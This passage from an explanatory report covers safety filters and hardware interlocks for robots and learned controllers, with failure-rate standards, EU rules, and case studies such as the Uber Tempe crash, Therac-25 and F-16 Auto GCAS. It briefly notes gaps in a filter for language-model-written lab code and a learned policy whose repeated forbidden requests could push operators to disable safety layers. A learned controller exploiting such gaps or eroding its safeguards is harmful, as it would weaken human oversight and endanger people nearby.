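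Tests like these have found different weaknesses in different filters. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) examined filters that predict the future with a learned model of the world. In situations unlike the training data, the model could predict that a robot close to failure would suddenly jump to a safe place. The filter then missed the danger, sometimes even for kinds of failure it had seen in training.

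*Shield-Loco* (2026) checks where a four-legged robot is about to put its feet. It greatly reduced violations, and the rest happened because the legs moved through unsafe positions on the way to safe footholds. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to find failures in all seven humanoid safety filters it tested, and concluded that such filters' guarantees hold only when their parameters suit the task and surroundings.

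A test can also include an opponent. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested safety filters on a simulated Unitree Go2 that had to jump a 25 cm gap, with 1,000 attempts per filter. A second learned policy chose where and in which direction to push the robot's body, with up to 30 newtons of force. A filter that only avoided failure rarely let the robot complete the jump. Another often got it across but didn't protect it afterwards. The most successful filter also required the robot to land safely and stay safe.

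Fixed filters need this kind of testing too, even when their rules are simple. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a filter for programs that a language model writes to control a trapped-ion experiment. The filter's designers tested it with 1,932 generated programs. It blocked every unsafe or forbidden request that it could evaluate and approved all the legitimate calibration programs. It couldn't evaluate some programs because the simulation couldn't run them. The filter also checks only the devices that the operator has listed, so it lets through commands to any other device.

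## How are physical interlocks certified, and do they stay switched on?

Proving a safety layer's logic correct doesn't help if the relay it controls has welded shut, so certification of physical interlocks concentrates on how often parts break and what happens when they do. It protects much less against people switching off a working layer or leaving it out of the next model.

### How often a stop circuit may fail

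Engineers call this field functional safety, and its main measure is the rate of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the machine unable to stop when it should, as when a relay contact sticks closed. A failure that stops the machine unnecessarily, such as a broken wire that cuts the power, counts as safe.

Two standards sort these rates into levels. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general and uses safety integrity levels (SIL). ISO 13849 covers machinery and uses performance levels (PL).

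| Dangerous failures per hour | PL | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | none |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 |

Designers reach the better levels by adding a second channel that can stop the machine on its own (redundancy) and automatic tests for faults. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that these tests detect.

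Take an emergency stop with two relays in series, so that either can cut the power. Suppose each relay fails dangerously 2 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, or once in 57 years on average. The tests detect 90% of these failures and keep the machine from restarting until someone repairs it. The circuit stays in service for 20 years (175,200 hours), and 2% of failures disable both relays at once, for example because their shared cabinet overheats. The circuit can then fail in two ways:

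- One relay fails unnoticed and later the other fails too. The rate is 0.1 × (2 × 10⁻⁶)² × 175,200 = 7.0 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. (Either relay can fail first, which doubles the rate, but an unnoticed fault is present for only half of the 20 years on average, which halves it again.)
- Both fail together. The rate is 0.02 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ = 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

The total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, which falls in PL d and SIL 2. A single relay would only reach PL c. With 99% diagnostic coverage, the total drops to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, which is PL e. Most of what remains comes from failures with a shared cause, so a third identical relay would barely help. To qualify for a level, the circuit must also meet the standards' requirements for its structure and development process.

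A rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour means one failure in about 1,000 years for a robot running day and night. A fleet of 10,000 such robots would have about ten failures a year, though each would cause harm only if the robot needed to stop before anyone noticed the fault.

These figures count parts that break. A speed limit that works perfectly but that someone has set too high doesn't count as a failure.

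A learned policy can still affect the failure rate, because switching wears out relays. ISO 13849 estimates a relay's dangerous failure rate from B10D, the number of operations after which 10% of samples have failed dangerously:

failures per hour = 0.1 × operations per hour ÷ B10D

A policy that repeatedly trips a mechanical interlock can wear it out. If B10D is 1.3 million, a relay that switches once an hour has a dangerous failure rate of 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Tripping it once a minute raises the rate to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶, more than double the value in the example.

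### Safe torque off and safely limited speed

Modern motor drives often replace the relays with electronics. IEC 61800-5-2 defines the safety functions such a drive can offer. The most basic is safe torque off, which blocks the signals that switch the drive's power transistors. The motor then produces no torque, whatever the policy or the joint controller outputs. Safe torque off doesn't brake the motor, so a spinning wheel coasts and a raised arm drops unless it has a separate brake.

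The safely limited speed function keeps a motor from exceeding a set speed. In a typical design, the safety electronics measure the speed independently and stop the motor if it exceeds the limit, but don't hold the speed just below it. The motor will therefore stop often unless the policy above this function keeps the speed within the limit.

Engineers test these functions by injecting faults. For the two-relay circuit, they might bridge one relay's contacts to imitate a weld and then press the stop button. The other relay should cut the power, and the circuit should not restart. They might also freeze a speed sensor's reading, short two wires or flip bits in the safety processor's memory. Detecting 90 of 100 representative faults supports a claim of 90% diagnostic coverage. But engineers can only inject faults they have thought of, so these tests provide little evidence about kinds of failure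 that nobody expected.

### Rules for robots and for safety functions that learn

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition replaced the 2011 one. Genorma's *ISO/FDIS 10218-1.2* dates the final ballot to October 2024. The 2011 edition generally required performance level d (PL d) with a structure that tolerates any single fault. The new edition states more explicitly which safety functions a robot needs and how reliable each must be.

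In Europe, the law is changing too. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006, partly because some machines can now learn new actions. It applies from 20 January 2027. (The first published version had 14 January, which a correction changed within days.)

Under the European Union's regulation, a manufacturer can certify a fixed logic unit without an outside body if the unit fully follows the official European standards. The regulation puts safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning on a stricter list, and certifying these always requires an outside body.

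Several requirements concern the boundary between the part that learns and the part that doesn't:

- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change them in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- The control system of a machine with self-evolving behavior must not cause it to act outside its defined task and movement space.
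- Safety software must record data about its decisions, and the manufacturer has to be able to produce the last year's data for the authorities.

The first two describe a hardwired safety layer almost exactly. A manufacturer could meet them by putting a fixed layer with fixed limits under any policy.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is less clear which systems the strict list covers. Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the term might cover only systems that keep learning after delivery, or also the far more common networks that engineers train and then freeze. The list therefore may or may not cover a frozen neural network that decides whether a person is in a robot's path.

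In July 2026, the EU clarified when an AI system fulfills a safety function. According to the preamble of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it does so if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant only for automation or better performance don't count. This definition belongs to the EU's AI Act, not the Machinery Regulation, but the same logic would leave most learned policies outside the strict list as long as something else provides the safety.

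The same law moved the detailed AI requirements for machines out of the AI Act. The European Commission now has to add them to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028, as IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) concludes that this regulation becomes the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. Until the requirements apply, designers of learned safety functions can consult ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that offers guidance but sets no requirements. IBF Solutions describes it as the first basis for developing such functions.

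### A robot that falls when the power goes

Safe torque off suits a conveyor belt, and most robot arms have brakes that clamp the joints when the power disappears. Neither solution works for a humanoid, which needs its motors to keep its balance, as the G1's fall in Beijing showed. With locked joints, a humanoid would tip over like a pole, and the head of a robot 1.3 m tall would hit the floor at about 6 m/s. (A robot that folds at the knees lands more gently.)

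This makes some ordinary rules awkward to apply. Under the Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy supply to the motors concerned. Another kind of stop may leave the power on if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition.

A humanoid could comply by sitting or kneeling down before cutting the power. But the controller that lowers it then becomes part of the safety function, because it keeps the robot from falling on someone, even though its provider might call it mere automation. Somebody then has to show that the controller fails rarely enough. Calculating a failure rate is routine for a relay, but a learned balance policy is much harder to certify because its errors depend on the situation and don't occur at a known random rate.

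No published ISO standard covers such robots in factories yet. According to the proposal for one, on the MTA's website, companies already use them and the existing standards leave them out. ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't apply to industrial sites.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", according to ISO's description of its scope. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, whose staff take part in the work. That schedule would put publication around the middle of 2028. In June 2026, the responsible committee was reviewing a first full draft. The next draft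 will need approval from at least 75% of the national members voting, followed by a final vote (ISO, 2025). A parallel European project has been running since January 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body.

Once finished, the standard will apply only to workplaces closed to the public. It excludes household robots and robots that a person steers the whole time. A revised ISO 13482 will cover service robots, and ISO listed it in June 2026 as a final draft awaiting approval.

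### The Uber crash

Certification assumes that the safety layer is switched on. In March 2018, a Volvo XC90 test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car's factory-installed automatic emergency brake could detect pedestrians, but it was switched off at the time.

The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

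- 5.6 seconds before impact, the system first detected the pedestrian. It classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path.
- 1.2 seconds before impact, at 43 mph, it recognized that a collision was imminent. It then suppressed its own braking for one second.
- 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. It wasn't designed to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a collision.
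- The car hit her at 39 mph.

Uber told the investigators that it had added the one-second delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary maneuvers. The human operator was supposed to take over during the delay, but the system gave no warning when it began. The operator had been looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show.

The car was about 22 m from the pedestrian when the system recognized the emergency. By a rough calculation, braking without delay at 7 m/s², the system's maximum, would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph if the brakes had reached full force immediately. The actual impact speed would have been higher because brakes take time to reach full force and the system also limited how quickly braking could increase.

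The Volvo's own automatic braking was a layer independent of Uber's software, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible. The systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to decide between conflicting commands. An earlier article, Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018), says Uber wanted to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The two explanations are consistent, since two systems sending conflicting commands to one brake could well make the car behave erratically.

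Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency brake on, in 20 variations of how the pedestrian might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real brake might have done worse. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of backup protection. After the crash, Uber made them available during automated driving, so the incompatibility was evidently an engineering problem it could solve.

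### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died of their injuries. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation of the accidents in 1993.

The Therac-20, the model before the Therac-25, had independent circuits to monitor the beam, and mechanical interlocks to prevent unsafe settings. The Therac-25's designers left out some of these protections, relied more on software for safety, and reused some of the older machine's code.

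One of the software errors behind the overdoses was also in the Therac-20, where it blew fuses but injured no one because the hardware stopped the beam. The old interlocks had hidden the error, so the code's good record was partly due to the hardware. Hamilton and colleagues found the same dependence in some of their docking policies, except that people wrote the Therac code, and nobody tested it with the interlocks removed before putting it into the new machine.

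False alarms also contributed to the Therac-25 accidents. The machine often paused with cryptic error messages, and operators could resume most treatments by pressing a single key. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 such malfunctions on some days. Operators got used to continuing, and in one accident this led to a second overdose within moments of the first. The manufacturer eventually added hardware protection that didn't rely on the software.

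### False trips and the people who deal with them

In Tempe and with the Therac-25, people had left out the interlocks or switched them off, and no learned policy had worked around them. False alarms explain only some of these decisions. Uber added its one-second delay in response to false alarms, but the reasons it gave for disabling the Volvo brake were mostly technical, and the Therac-25's designers apparently trusted their software too much.

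False trips are still a weak point of certification, because the levels in the table cover only dangerous failures. A layer can reach PL e and still stop the machine so often that nobody wants to use it. Broken parts rarely cause false trips. If each relay in the stop circuit also failed safe 2 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, the two together would cause one false stop in about 29 years. Sensing is a bigger problem. A detector that checks for people 50 times a second, with one false detection per 10 million checks, would stop its robot about every 56 hours. A warehouse with 100 such robots would have about 43 false stops a day, and somebody might have to walk over and restart the robot each time.

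The Machinery Regulation allows a machine to run with a protective device disabled, for maintenance for example, but only in a mode that disables all other modes. In that mode, hazardous movements may happen only while a person holds down a control and under conditions that reduce the risk. The machine must also prevent anyone from triggering a hazardous movement through a sensor. These rules make it harder to leave a guard off for convenience. They don't apply to cars on public roads, and they can't stop a manufacturer from designing a weaker safety layer.

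A learned policy could add to the pressure to switch the layer off. If the policy keeps requesting forbidden actions, the layer interrupts work as often as one with a faulty sensor, even though each intervention is justified. Training a policy to avoid triggering its layer might therefore also make people more willing to keep the layer on. This is an inference, because the training experiments measured how often the layer intervened, not how operators responded.

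### A layer designed not to interfere

The F-16's automatic ground-collision system, Auto GCAS, shows that designers can plan for this. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* gives its main requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. For example, if the system can't verify which way up the aircraft is, it switches itself off, since a recovery based on a wrong reading could fly the aircraft into the ground.
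2. Do not interfere. If no collision is imminent, it stays inactive.
3. Avoid ground collisions.

The system's actual purpose ranks last among its priorities. The FAA VAIL Project, which is building open-source versions for other aircraft, explains that pilots will turn off a system that constantly interferes, and then it protects nobody. The drawback of this ranking is that the system does nothing when it can't clearly identify a situation as dangerous. Pilots can also override a recovery.

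The record suggests the trade was worthwhile. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground had accounted for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since it entered service in late 2014. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because its count is older. According to the FAA VAIL Project's description, written more than eight years after the system was introduced, no F-16 equipped with it had crashed this way.

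The counts come from organizations that built or promote the system, and each "save" relies on a judgment that the pilot wouldn't have recovered alone. But the absence of crashes is hard to dismiss, because this kind of accident used to be the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots. The U.S. Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in spring 2026, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

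The F-16's system can intervene late because the aircraft can climb steeply. AFRL describes a recovery at the last instant, which leaves pilots free to fly low until then. A heavy transport aircraft has to start recovering earlier or turn away, which makes nuisance interventions harder to avoid.

### Data-center cooling

One of the best-known examples of a learned controller in regular service within fixed limits is the system that manages cooling in Google's data centers. In August 2018, Google and its AI company DeepMind announced that the system was controlling the cooling directly, after two years of only making recommendations to the operators.

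Every five minutes, neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperatures. The system discards combinations that would break its safety constraints or whose effects it can't predict confidently. It sends the most efficient of the rest to the data center, where the local control system checks the settings again against limits set by the operators. If the AI loses contact or breaks a constraint, ordinary rule-based control takes over, and the operators can also switch to it at any time.

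Energy savings rose from about 12% to about 30% over the first nine months. Google and DeepMind had kept the system within narrower limits than the equipment required, accepting smaller savings in return for reliability. In 2022, DeepMind reported trials of a reinforcement learning controller at two other commercial sites, where it saved about 9% and 13%.

This arrangement suits cooling because temperatures in a large building change over minutes, which gives the local system time to check each command, and because handing control back to the old rules is safe. A humanoid robot in mid-stride has neither the time for such checks nor a similarly safe fallback.
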